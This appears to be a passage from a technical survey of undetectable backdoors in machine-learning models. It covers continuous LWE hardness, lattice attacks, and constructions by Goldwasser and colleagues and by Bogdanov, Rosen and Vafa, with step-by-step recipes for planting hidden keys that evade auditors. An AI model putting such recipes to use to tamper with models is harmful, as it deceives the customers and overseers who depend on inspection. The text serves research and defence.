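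Anyone who knows s can see the layers by computing ⟨y, s⟩ for a few vectors. Projecting the vectors onto a slightly different direction mixes in ordinary Gaussian variation, which blurs the layers once the angle reaches about 1/γ, or three degrees in this example. In 400 dimensions, a random direction has a less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of being that close to s.

Standard statistics such as the covariance matrix do not help much either. The variance along s differs from 1 by an amount that shrinks roughly like e^(−2π²γ²), which is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ for γ = 20. The number of samples a tester needs is about the inverse square of this difference. That number is polynomial in n if γ is a constant times √(log n), which makes the backdoor easy to detect, but exponential if γ is of the order of √n.

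Bruna and colleagues also prove that statistical-query algorithms, which have access only to averages, need a superpolynomial number of queries to solve the homogeneous problem, even if the averages have superpolynomial precision. When γ is at least on the order of √n, they need exponentially many queries, even with exponential precision. The even spacing of the layers makes the proof simpler than earlier ones for related mixtures.

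Lattice algorithms, however, can work on individual samples. In 2021 Song, Ilias Zadik and Bruna showed that LLL recovers the secret direction when the noise β is exponentially small, even though statistical-query algorithms still fail in that case. The assumption therefore needs β to be at least one over a polynomial, a requirement that does not follow from the statistical-query lower bound.

### From lattices to pancakes

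Regev's reduction turns an LWE solver into a quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice. It uses a companion of the given lattice called the dual, which consists of all vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. The reduction repeats three steps:

1. Take a supply of lattice points drawn from a wide Gaussian around the origin. The first supply is easy to make from any basis.
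2. Given a target close to a dual point, take its inner products with the supply. These give noisy equations for the coordinates of the dual point, and the LWE solver finds it.
3. Use this ability to produce new lattice points from a Gaussian about half as wide.

After enough rounds, the points are short vectors. The third step needs a quantum computer, which prepares a superposition of displaced dual points, uses step 2 to erase the record of which point each one came from, and applies a quantum Fourier transform. Step 2 would be no use here on an ordinary computer, because anyone who made a target by displacing a dual point would already know that point.

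Chris Peikert found a classical reduction from GapSVP to learning with errors in 2009, but for ordinary GapSVP it needs an exponentially large modulus. In 2013 Zvika Brakerski, Adeline Langlois and colleagues reduced the modulus to polynomial size, but their reduction starts from lattices of much lower dimension.

Bruna and colleagues adapted Regev's quantum argument to apply directly to CLWE when γ is at least 2√n. Their Gaussians have variance 1/(2π) per coordinate, so with unit variance the condition becomes γ of at least about 0.8√n. Regev's theorem also uses 2√n as the minimum noise level, and according to Bruna and colleagues, γ in CLWE corresponds to the absolute noise level in LWE.

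*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a more direct reduction, which turns LWE samples into CLWE samples without a quantum computer and uses LWE as a black box. Suppose the LWE secret s has integer entries and length r. Dividing a and b by q puts every coordinate of a on a fine grid between 0 and 1 and makes the equation hold modulo 1. A little Gaussian noise then fills the gaps in the grid. This changes the inner product by an amount proportional to r, so the original noise σ has to be well above r to hide the change.

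The coordinates are now uniform, but in CLWE they must be Gaussian. The reduction adds a random whole number to each coordinate, chosen so that the result follows a Gaussian distribution. Because the secret also consists of whole numbers, this changes the inner product by a whole number, which disappears modulo 1. Finally, the reduction rescales everything and applies a random rotation to make the secret direction uniform. The result is a CLWE problem in which γ is r times a logarithmic factor.

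The usual LWE secret is a random vector modulo q, which is too long for this. Earlier work had reduced standard LWE to LWE with secrets of +1s and −1s, which have length √n. Gupte and colleagues extend this to sparse secrets, with only k non-zero coordinates. For example, if LWE is hard in dimension 500 with modulus 2¹², a sparse version in a million dimensions could use k = 2,000. This makes γ, and therefore the number of layers, about 22 times smaller than with a secret of +1s and −1s in the same dimension. Sparsity is useful for backdoors because adding a sparse key to an input changes only a few of its coordinates.

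In the table, ℓ is the dimension of the original LWE problem where it differs from n, α is the noise relative to the modulus, and the parameters omit constant factors and most logarithmic factors.

| Reduction | Source | Conditions | What comes out | Quantum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GapSVP and SIVP to LWE | Regev | αq above 2√n | Lattice factor n/α | Yes |
| GapSVP to LWE | Brakerski and colleagues | Polynomial modulus | Lattices of dimension about √n | No |
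| GapSVP and SIVP to CLWE | Bruna and colleagues | γ at least 2√n, γ/β polynomial | Polynomial lattice factor | Yes |
| LWE to CLWE | Gupte and colleagues | Whole-number secret of length r, σ well above r | γ ≈ r, β ≈ σ/q | No |
| LWE to CLWE, any secret | Gupte and colleagues | n well above ℓ·log₂ q | γ ≈ √n, β ≈ σ√n/q | No |
| LWE to sparse CLWE | Gupte and colleagues | k·log₂(n/k) well above ℓ·log₂ q | γ ≈ √(k·log n), β ≈ σ√k/q | No |
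| CLWE to LWE | Gupte and colleagues | Discrete CLWE secret | An LWE solver also solves CLWE | No |

With the last reduction, CLWE and LWE are known to be nearly equivalent. For discrete secrets, each is hard if the other is, so the record of attacks on LWE applies to CLWE too.

How small γ can be while CLWE stays hard depends on how hard LWE is. If we assume only that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, γ can be n to any fixed positive power. Most cryptographers expect that LWE in dimension ℓ takes time 2^(ℓ^ε) for every ε below 1. Under this stronger assumption, Gupte and colleagues show that CLWE remains hard with γ only slightly above √(log n). The covariance test succeeds at √(log n), so there is only a small gap between the values of γ for which CLWE is hard under this assumption and those for which a simple statistical test works.

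Work in statistics also gives some support for the hardness of CLWE. Each pancake is close to a flattened Gaussian, so the whole stack is close to a mixture of Gaussians, and an algorithm that estimated the density of any such mixture would reveal the layers. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied mixtures for decades. Their algorithms run in polynomial time when the number of components is constant, and Gupte and colleagues show that slightly more than log n components are already too many for a polynomial-time algorithm if LWE is as hard as expected. A fast CLWE algorithm would therefore also go beyond anything that research on these mixtures has produced.

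### What a worst-case reduction guarantees

A worst-case reduction rules out one kind of failure, in which the underlying lattice problem is hard but the random instances are easy. Other cryptosystems have failed this way, including many based on the knapsack problem, whose general form is NP-hard.

The survey *The Complexity of the Shortest Vector Problem* reports that GapSVP is NP-hard, under randomized reductions, for constant approximation factors, and solvable in polynomial time for a factor of 2ⁿ. Regev's reduction needs a factor of at least about n, and nobody has proved NP-hardness there. The reduction therefore does not show that LWE is as hard as an NP-hard problem.

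Such a proof is unlikely to appear. In 2005 Dorit Aharonov and Regev proved that for factors above about √n, both possible answers to GapSVP have short proofs that an efficient algorithm can check. If such a problem were NP-hard, every "no" answer to an NP problem would also have a short proof, which few complexity theorists expect. OpenAI recently made progress on smaller factors by proving that a related problem, finding the lattice point closest to a given target, is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400). This is the first unconditional result for a fixed power of n, but the factor reaches 2 only when n is 2⁴⁰⁰.

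The reductions also involve large parameter losses. In the classical chain, CLWE in n dimensions inherits its hardness from GapSVP in about √n dimensions. The hardness of CLWE in 10,000 dimensions therefore rests on lattices of dimension 100, where a desktop computer can find the shortest vector. The classical chain gives no guarantee of hardness at this size, although the CLWE problem itself may be far too hard to solve.

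Designers of real systems mostly ignore the reductions when they choose parameters. Regev's theorem would require errors with a standard deviation of about 18 in dimension 512. The smallest version of the encryption standard ML-KEM uses a standard deviation of about 1.2, because larger errors would cause decryption failures or require bigger keys. Security estimates for the standard are based instead on how much computation the best known attacks need.

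A similar loss can occur between the hard problem and the cryptosystem built on it. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that the security theorem for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, has a non-tight reduction, so the guaranteed difficulty of breaking Kyber may be well below that of solving the underlying problem.

### Attacks on ordinary computers

The main algorithm for attacking LWE is BKZ, a stronger relative of LLL. It repeatedly finds shortest vectors in blocks of b dimensions and uses them to improve the basis. Larger blocks give shorter vectors, but sieving, one of the fastest known methods for each block, takes about 2^(0.292b) operations. For LWE with polynomial q and σ, the necessary block size grows in proportion to n, so the attack takes exponential time.

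An attacker can use BKZ in two ways. In the primal attack, the attacker builds a lattice in which the LWE errors form an unusually short vector, then searches for that vector. In the dual attack, the attacker searches for small multipliers that cancel the secret, as in the example with the coefficients (11, 5). A single cancellation gives only a faint signal, so the attacker combines very many of them, usually guesses part of the secret, and scores each guess by how clearly the signal appears.

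Cryptographers have argued about this scoring since 2022. That year MATZOV, a unit of the Israeli military, published a dual attack that it said lowered the security of all three Kyber versions below the targets of the US standards process. In 2023 Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles objected to the analysis's assumption that the contributions to each score are independent. They showed that this assumption contradicts proven theorems in some cases, and that in experiments wrong guesses get high scores more often than it implies.

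In 2025 Kévin Carrier and colleagues changed the attack and analysed it without the disputed assumption. They estimated the security of the three Kyber versions at 3.5, 11.9 and 12.3 bits below the targets of 143, 207 and 272 bits. This is roughly what MATZOV had claimed, although the objection to the proof seems to have been right. Attacking the smallest version still takes about 2¹³⁹ operations, in a model that does not count the work of accessing vast amounts of memory. A security loss of this size matters to a standards body, but the attack still takes exponential time, so it does not affect the assumption in the backdoor theorems.

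Smaller improvements come from combining methods. Under current heuristics, for example, guessing part of the secret and using lattice reduction on the rest lowers the exponent of the primal attack by a constant fraction. This was the first such improvement since 2015 for the family of encryption schemes concerned.

Machine learning has so far been less of a threat to LWE than mathematics done by AI. *NoMod* (2025) attacks the module version of LWE by treating the wrap-around modulo q as corrupted data in an otherwise ordinary regression. At the dimensions of ML-KEM-512, it recovers only sparse secrets. Other attacks at these dimensions have taken more than a day to recover secrets with 9 to 11 non-zero entries. An ML-KEM-512 secret has around 350, so these attacks provide little evidence about the standard's security. They are more relevant to sparse CLWE, where Snoogle has to keep k large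 enough to prevent them.

### Quantum attacks and algebraic structure

*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain polynomial ratios of modulus to noise. Through Regev's reduction, the algorithm would have solved GapSVP and SIVP on all lattices within a factor of about n^4.5. The best factor previously reached in polynomial time was exponential, as Aaronson explained in *That IACR preprint* (2024). The algorithm would not quite have broken the main lattice cryptosystems, which use smaller ratios. Commenting on the paper, Schneier on Security noted in 2024 that researchers had spent decades trying to break lattice systems with ordinary computers but had done much less work on quantum attacks.

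Chen withdrew the claim because a mistake in the ninth step invalidated it. If it had been correct, the quantum reductions would no longer have been evidence of hardness at those factors, even against a bank with only ordinary computers, because they assume that quantum computers cannot solve the lattice problems. The classical reduction of Gupte and colleagues assumes only that ordinary computers cannot solve them.

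In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon caused a second alarm by posting a draft of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is about hidden symmetries. Regev had shown that a standard way of solving this problem would also find the shortest vector in lattices where that vector is much shorter than all others. According to the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2026), the draft made everyone "freak out for about a week". Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then proved a theorem that rules out the draft's approach, and said they knew of no meaningful way around it. Simon revised the draft in October, but the theorem still stands.

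The successful attacks of 2026 all exploited extra structure. Straznickas and Weis used the symmetry of HAWK's lattice to reduce key recovery to finding shortest vectors in dimension n/2 + 1, where n is the degree of the underlying ring. This dimension is 257 for HAWK-512. HAWK's security rests on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices, so the attack does not carry over to LWE.

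The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November is closer to LWE. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA replace the random numbers in LWE with polynomials. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, a 2-by-2 table of polynomials with 256 coefficients each replaces a 512-by-512 table of numbers, so a key needs 1,024 random numbers instead of 262,144. The polynomials follow the rule X²⁵⁶ = −1, so multiplying by X shifts the coefficients and changes one sign. The corresponding lattices therefore have many symmetries that a random lattice lacks.

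Until then, attackers had made little use of these symmetries. Kyber's official analysis, quoted on the cr.yp.to blog, treats the problem as plain LWE because the best known attacks ignore the structure. CIRG gives the new algorithm's running time as n^(poly(k)·log n), where n is the degree of the polynomials and k, called the rank, is the width of the table. The running time therefore grows extremely fast with k, which the standards increase for more security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the related signature standard FN-DSA uses degrees of 512 or 1024, which are far too small for the speedup to appear.

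Experts disagree about how reassuring this is. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) reports Peikert's view that the attack produces a lattice of huge dimension and that avoiding this would take new ideas. It also reports Aaronson's reply that ML-KEM-512 has a rank of only 2, so its protection comes mainly from an enormous constant factor, and such factors often shrink. Aaronson seems right that rank 2 leaves little margin if the method improves, and CIRG expects improvements soon. But nobody has shown that these improvements would make the attack require less computation than the older ones.

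Structured lattices have also become slightly easier for ordinary computers to attack. CIRG mentions separate classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and run in slightly less than exponential time.

Neither result applies to plain LWE or to the CLWE problem derived from it. The structure exists to make keys small, which Snoogle doesn't need because a network's weights already take up plenty of space. Aaronson expects post-quantum cryptography to fall back on generic LWE, and recalls asking in 2022 why the standards had not accepted larger keys from the start. One such system, FrodoKEM, already exists, and KIberblick notes that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency describes it as the more conservative choice.

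CIRG counts Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence for their security. But News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Steven Galbraith, who points out that Anthropic has not said how long the project ran or how much computing power it used.

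## The Fourier-feature backdoor and its reliance on CLWE

In the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, Snoogle runs the bank's chosen training algorithm exactly as specified and tampers only with its random numbers. This adds nothing like the signature backdoor's verifier, which anyone can find by reading the weights. The proof that no efficient inspector will notice the tampering relies on the hardness of CLWE.

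### A frozen layer of cosines

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by comparing it with the training examples. The kernel is the function that scores how similar two inputs are. Rahimi and Recht's method avoids computing it for every pair by passing each input through m random features. For an input x with D coordinates, one feature is

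φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + θ)),

where g is a vector of D independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and θ is a random phase between 0 and 1. The trainer draws a g and a θ for each feature and never changes them. Training affects only the last layer, which assigns a weight to each feature. The network outputs the sign of the score

S(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

For two inputs at distance r, the average of φ(x)φ(x′) over the random choices is half of exp(−2π²r²). With enough features, comparing the feature vectors of two inputs therefore closely approximates this Gaussian kernel. Goldwasser and colleagues use m features, with m on the order of D·log(D/εδ)/ε², which keeps the error in the kernel below about ε everywhere at once, except with probability δ.

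This method suits Snoogle because the data have no influence on an honest first layer. The bank expects to find random vectors there.

### How the key flips every cosine

The backdoor key is a vector v with d non-zero coordinates out of D and a length of 2√d. Snoogle draws each g from a pancake distribution along the direction of v. In the pancakes of the previous section, the inner product with the secret was close to a whole number. Snoogle shifts the layers by half a step, so that

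⟨g, v⟩ = j + ½ + η

for some whole number j and a tiny error η. To activate the backdoor on x, Snoogle adds v to it. Each feature then becomes

cos(2π(⟨g, x + v⟩ + θ)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + θ) + 2πj + π + 2πη) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + θ) + 2πη).

The full turns 2πj have no effect, the half turn π reverses the sign, and η changes the cosine by at most 2π|η|. Because every feature changes sign, the score does too, whatever the last layer's weights are. Without the half-step shift, adding the key would leave every cosine almost unchanged.

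The errors can stop the decision from flipping when the score is close to zero. If every |η| is at most τ and the weight vector has length 1, the errors change the score by at most 2π√m·τ in total, so the decision is certain to flip if |S(x)| is larger than this. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that training the last layer always produces a weight vector of length 1 for which |S(x)|, the margin, is at least one over a polynomial in m on every valid input. They need this assumption only to prove that the key works, and undetectability does not depend on it.

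The condition is quite demanding because S is continuous. If the valid inputs form a connected region and the network gives both answers there, S must be zero somewhere in that region. So the condition can hold only if there are gaps between inputs, as with images whose pixel values are whole numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues mention two ways to relax it. One is to guarantee a flip only for inputs with enough margin. The other is for Snoogle to use ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples when an input is very near the boundary.

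Their proof also doesn't properly justify how small it makes τ. It sets τ to d^(−b) with b > a + 10, where m^(−a) is the margin, but *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* points out that the right b depends on how fast m grows compared with d. The gap is easy to repair, since b can be any constant. In that paper's test networks, with 1,200 features and d = 10, the key flipped 87% of predictions when τ was 1/10 and more than 99% when it was 1/1000.

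### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

The exact hypothesis of the theorem is that at least one of SIVP and GapSVP, with an approximation factor polynomial in the dimension, has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm. The proof turns an efficient detector of backdoored networks into a quantum algorithm for both problems:

1. As the first section explained, a solver can use a detector of backdoored networks to tell Snoogle's vectors from Gaussian ones.
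2. The solver can then recognize ordinary pancakes in d dimensions. It picks d random positions out of D, copies the coordinates of each vector into them, and fills the other positions with fresh Gaussian numbers. Gaussian vectors stay Gaussian, and pancakes become samples from Snoogle's distribution.
3. The solver can also solve CLWE. Given CLWE samples (y, z), it keeps the vectors y for which z is very close to ½. If z is random, the vectors it keeps are Gaussian. If z depends on the secret, they are pancakes shifted by half a step. The solver discards most samples but still needs only polynomially many.
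4. By the quantum reduction of Bruna and colleagues, an efficient CLWE solver gives an efficient quantum algorithm for SIVP and GapSVP on every lattice of dimension d.

Only the last step uses a quantum computer, and the classical reduction of Gupte and colleagues can replace that step. The last step also determines the key's length, because it requires γ to be at least 2√d. With Gaussians of variance 1, about 0.8√d would be enough, so the key could be 2.5 times shorter.

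An efficient algorithm that recovered the secret direction from pancake samples would give the bank both the key and proof of tampering. It might return −v instead of v, but −v works equally well because the negative of a half-integer is also a half-integer.

### What sparsity costs

A key that changed every coordinate of a million-coordinate input would have length 2,000. To make the change smaller, Goldwasser and colleagues set d to D^(1/c) for a constant c of Snoogle's choice. But d is also the dimension of the lattices in the hypothesis, so a less conspicuous key relies on an easier lattice problem. For D = 1,000,000:

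| c | Coordinates changed, and lattice dimension | Length of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 32 | 11 |

A larger c does not weaken the theorem, because any polynomial in D is also a polynomial in D^(1/c). But for a network of fixed size, the choice of c matters a great deal. The Darmstadt lattice challenge is a public contest to find very short vectors in random lattices. CWI, a Dutch research institute, reports in *New code breaking record for quantum-safe cryptography* that its researchers solved the challenge in dimension 180 in 52 days. XJTLU (2026), a university in Suzhou, China, reports that its team reached dimension 200 in March 2025 and has since solved dimension 210. With c = 3, the lattice dimension is less than half of 210, so the hypothesis gives no protection.

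With c = 2, the dimension of 1,000 seems large enough to make finding a shortest vector infeasible, but the hypothesis concerns approximately shortest vectors, which are easier to find. If the running time of sieving grows as 2^(0.292d), finding a shortest vector in dimension 1,000 takes about 2²³⁰ times as much work as in dimension 210. The reduction of Bruna and colleagues, however, has an approximation factor of roughly d/β, where β is the noise in the CLWE samples. Since β has to be smaller than τ, the proof's choice of b makes β less than d^(−10), so the factor is more than 10³³ for d = 1,000. In practice, the LLL algorithm usually finds a vector within a factor of about 1.02^d of the shortest, which is less than 10¹⁰ in this dimension, so it would usually solve the approximate problem.

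The proof's parameters therefore give a lattice problem that is already easy at d = 1,000. For the problem to be hard for LLL alone, d would have to be several thousand. Snoogle could use a larger τ in practice, as in the test networks, which would allow more noise and a smaller factor. But to know how secure the result is, one would have to estimate how much computation a direct attack on the pancakes would take, as the designers of ML-KEM did for their version of LWE.

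Losing the guarantee does not give the bank a way to detect the backdoor. With c = 3, an auditor attacking the 100-dimensional problem would first have to find the 100 relevant coordinates among a million, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose them. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues does not count the secrecy of these positions toward the backdoor's security, because the solver chooses them itself in step 2.

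The reduction to sparse CLWE by Gupte and colleagues accounts for the hidden positions of the non-zero coordinates. For a modulus of 2¹² and 1,000 non-zero coordinates out of a million, it can start from LWE in a dimension well below 830. If the auditor knew the positions, the limit would be 83. A larger modulus, which Snoogle may need to keep the noise small, lowers both limits.

The million-coordinate network would also need about two billion features, according to the formula for m with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and constant factors ignored, so its first layer would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ weights. The test networks in the 2026 implementation had at most 128 input coordinates and keys with at most 40 non-zero coordinates. They passed every statistical test for tampering, but sizes this small have no cryptographic meaning, according to the paper that reports them.

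### Why the key gives no extra power

The 2022 definition does not require that changing the output be harder without the key than with it. Backdoor strength compares the key holder's ability to change the output with that of the best efficient attacker who lacks the key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa report that the Fourier-feature backdoor has strength less than one, meaning that an attacker without the key can do better than the key holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

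The reason is the kernel exp(−2π²r²), which falls from 1 at distance r = 0 to 0.82 at 0.1, 0.29 at 0.25, 0.007 at 0.5 and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at 1. Suppose an attacker moves an application by a distance of 1 in a random direction. In high dimensions, this direction is almost perpendicular to the line from the application to any training example, so the move adds about 1 to the squared distance between them. The application's similarity to every training example therefore shrinks by a factor of about 400 million.

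After such a move, what the network learned from the data has almost no effect on the score. The score's sign depends mostly on the random error from using a finite number of features, so it is close to a coin toss. An attacker who can query the model and tries ten random moves has only about a one in a thousand chance of failing to flip the decision. Each move has length 1, compared with 63 for Snoogle's key at c = 2 and 20 at c = 3. An attacker who can read the weights can probably flip the decision with an even smaller change by following the gradient of the score.

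The 2026 implementation provides some experimental support. A random fake key flipped about 49% of the predictions. The paper describes this as chance level and takes it as a sign that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key. That is a fair reading, but it also means that someone without the real key can flip a prediction about half the time by using a random one.

Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the key makes a far smaller change than natural adversarial examples need. They put the natural distance at around √D, which is 1,000 in the example. This figure is an upper limit from a general geometric result about how far a random point can typically be from the decision boundary of any non-trivial classifier, and the boundary of a Fourier-feature network can be much closer. They also cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers have some resistance to adversarial attacks.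 But with a kernel this narrow, a network could keep its answers stable over a distance of 20 or 63 only if training examples filled the space in between, which no realistic data set can do in so many dimensions.

Snoogle cannot solve the problem by using a wider kernel, because this lengthens the key in the same proportion. Shortening the key does not help either. As the previous section explained, pancakes can be detected from the covariance matrix unless e^(−2π²γ²) is negligible, where γ is the length of the key. This is also the value of the kernel at distance γ, so if a key is long enough to avoid detection by the covariance test, a random move of the same length would scramble the output too.

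The hardness of CLWE thus keeps the tampering secret but does not show that the key gives its holder any extra power. The key is still convenient because it works on the first attempt without access to the model, which matters to a customer who can apply for a loan only once. But the theorem has little bearing on robust classifiers. Its honest networks already have adversarial examples at a much shorter distance than the length of the key, so the backdoor does not make a robust model fragile. The 2026 paper gives a construction with a proven strength far above one, but for a different kind of adversarial example.

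### Control over the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are randomly drawn and then stay fixed, while training adjusts every layer of most networks. The researchers leave open whether the backdoor can survive such training.

A rough calculation suggests that the backdoor is fragile. If the bank adds a random number with standard deviation 0.01 to every first-layer weight, the inner product of each g with a key of length 63 changes by about 0.63, which is enough to destroy the half-integer pattern. For an ordinary input of length 1, the inner product changes by only about 0.01, so the network's other answers should stay nearly the same. Adding the key to an input would still scramble the output, but no more reliably than any other large change to the input. The bank could add this noise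 without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

The construction also requires Snoogle to choose the random numbers. Snoogle runs the right algorithm on the right data, so a cryptographic proof that it did so would not expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The bank could supply the random numbers, Snoogle could prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol that is secure as long as one server is honest. Such proofs take considerably more work than the training. The remedies also assume that the bank knows which algorithm it wants and is only buying computing power. A bank that relies on Snoogle's expertise to design the training procedure has no specification to check the work against.

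Finally, the theorem covers inspection of the model but not of the applications that customers submit. Snoogle adds the same vector every time, and the 2026 implementation paper notes that a repeated offset could show up in stored inputs. Because the backdoor is replicable, one stored application and its cleaned version would reveal the key.

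## Backdoors hidden almost without assumptions, and the lattice problem that protects them

The secrecy of the Fourier-feature backdoor depends on CLWE, and its key gives no power that other attackers lack. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa published a different construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They prove without any hardness assumption that even a tester with unlimited computing power will probably miss the tampering. They need an assumption only to prove that nobody without the key can do what the key holder can.

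### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

The result covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. An honest trainer fills A with independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1 and never changes them.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. If two vectors enter these layers at distance r, the outputs are between αr and βr apart.
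- The inputs consist of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random compression of this kind is common in data processing. By a 1984 lemma of William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss, it roughly preserves the distances within any set of points fixed in advance, provided the set is not too large. The condition on the later layers is more restrictive. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs sends some directions to zero, so only the first layer may compress. This excludes most classifiers, which must reduce their input to a handful of outputs. The paper's example of a network that meets the condition is an embedding network, which turns each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists.

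Suppose the bank buys an embedding network from Snoogle to spot documents that customers have submitted twice. The bank treats two scans as copies if their outputs are very close. Snoogle's backdoor key is a vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to any scan x barely changes the output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az. The key moves Ax by at most κ√(mn), where κ is a very small number that Snoogle chooses, while a random vector of +1s and −1s would typically move it by about √(mn).

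In the loan backdoor, a small change to the application reversed the decision. Here a change to the scan leaves the output almost unchanged, which is less useful to a fraudster. Snoogle cannot make two documents of its choice match. Changing every pixel by one is hardly visible, so Snoogle would have to add a large multiple of z to make the scans look different, and that would produce the same scan covered in speckle. The paper leaves open whether a trainer could hide stronger forms of control. The key is also replicable, like the key to the Fourier-feature backdoor.

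A trainer could also use the key honestly, to prove who made a model. Anyone can check a claimed key z by running the network on two inputs, 0 and z, and comparing the outputs. This proof works only once because it reveals z, but the paper suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker without revealing z, would make it reusable.

### Planting the key

Snoogle starts with the key and builds the matrix around it:

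1. Draw the n signs of z at random.
2. For each row of A, draw a number b from a Gaussian distribution of variance n, restricted to the range from −κ√n to κ√n.
3. Draw a vector g of n independent Gaussian numbers and use g − ((⟨g, z⟩ − b)/n)·z as the row.

The last step changes g only along z, and it makes the row's inner product with z exactly b. For example, let z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and g = (0.9, −0.4, 1.1, 0.2), which have inner product 2.6. With b = 0, the row becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.45, −0.45), whose inner product with z is 0. The correction changes each entry by about 1/√n, which is large here because n is only 4, but is about 0.001 for a million inputs. Snoogle then trains the later layers honestly.

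### Why the matrix looks Gaussian

A vector of signs is a solution of A if its inner product with every row of A is between −κ√n and κ√n, and N(A) is the number of solutions. Snoogle's procedure gives the same distribution as drawing a Gaussian matrix and a random sign vector z, and redrawing both until z is a solution. A matrix with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to be kept, so the probability density of the planted matrix is the Gaussian density multiplied by N(A) and divided by the average of N. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the planted matrix would be exactly Gaussian.

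There are 2ⁿ sign vectors, and a given vector satisfies each row's constraint with probability about 0.8κ, so the average number of solutions is about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ. Snoogle sets κ to a constant multiple of 2^(−n/m), which makes this average large. An honest matrix therefore usually has equally good solutions too, but Snoogle knows a solution for the backdoored matrix.

How much N varies from one matrix to another depends on pairs of sign vectors. If two vectors have correlation ρ and one is a solution, each row raises the probability that the other is also a solution by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). Typical pairs are nearly perpendicular, with ρ² around 1/n, so the factor is about 1 + 1/(2n) per row and 1 + m/(2n) for all m rows. Nearly parallel pairs have a much larger factor, but they are exponentially rare. The average of N² is therefore only slightly larger than the square of the average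 of N, so N is usually close to its average.

The full proof loses a logarithmic factor and bounds the total variation distance between planted and Gaussian matrices by a constant times

√((m/n)·log(n/m) + e^(−cm)),

where c is a positive constant. This is roughly √(m/n). Because Snoogle trains the later layers in the ordinary way, the distance between the finished models is no larger. The same bound applies to everything that a tester could measure, including accuracy.

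### A simple test that nearly reaches the bound

A distance of √(m/n) shrinks only polynomially, so it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also show that an efficient test can distinguish the two cases with an advantage close to this distance. The auditor sums the squares of all the entries of A. For an honest matrix, the sum averages mn. Each planted row has almost no variation along z, so the average for a planted matrix is about m lower. The standard deviation is about √(2mn), so the shift is about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations.

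For a network with a million inputs and 10,000 rows, n/m is 100. The shift is 0.07 standard deviations, and an auditor who flags totals below mn − m/2 has an advantage of about 0.03. That advantage is nearly useless for judging one model, but if Snoogle sold many models, each with a newly planted matrix, auditors could pool their totals. With 1,800 models, the combined shift would be three standard deviations.

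The Fourier-feature backdoor has the opposite weakness. A tester with unlimited time can find the stripes, but pooling models does not help an efficient tester if the lattice assumption holds. In the 2026 construction, a tester with unlimited time can do little better than one that adds up squares.

### How much power the key gives

The key holder can change any input and keep the change in the output below about β√(mn)·2^(−n/m). To measure backdoor strength, the paper compares this with the smallest change that an efficient attacker without the key can produce for any two different inputs. Under the lattice assumption, the strength is at least of the order of

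(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε)),

where ε is any positive constant. In the example, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and the denominator is about 10⁵. The strength is therefore around 10²⁵ if the later layers preserve distances exactly and one ignores constants and the small extra power of m.

Extra layers quickly weaken the guarantee. The paper's networks use the leaky ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and usually multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Two different vectors of negative numbers move 100 times closer together at each layer, and the proof has to allow for an attacker who exploits this shrinkage instead of A. In the example, 12 layers would reduce the guaranteed strength to about 13, and one more would bring it below 1. Wider networks can have more layers and still keep a strong guarantee. With m = √n, it is still exponential in √n at a depth of n^(1/4).

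The proof shows that a successful attacker could solve a problem about Gaussian matrices. If an attacker finds inputs x₁ and x₂ with nearly equal outputs, then A(x₁ − x₂) must be small, because the later layers cannot shrink distances much. The difference x₁ − x₂ is then a non-zero vector of small whole numbers that A sends almost to zero, and the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find such a vector.

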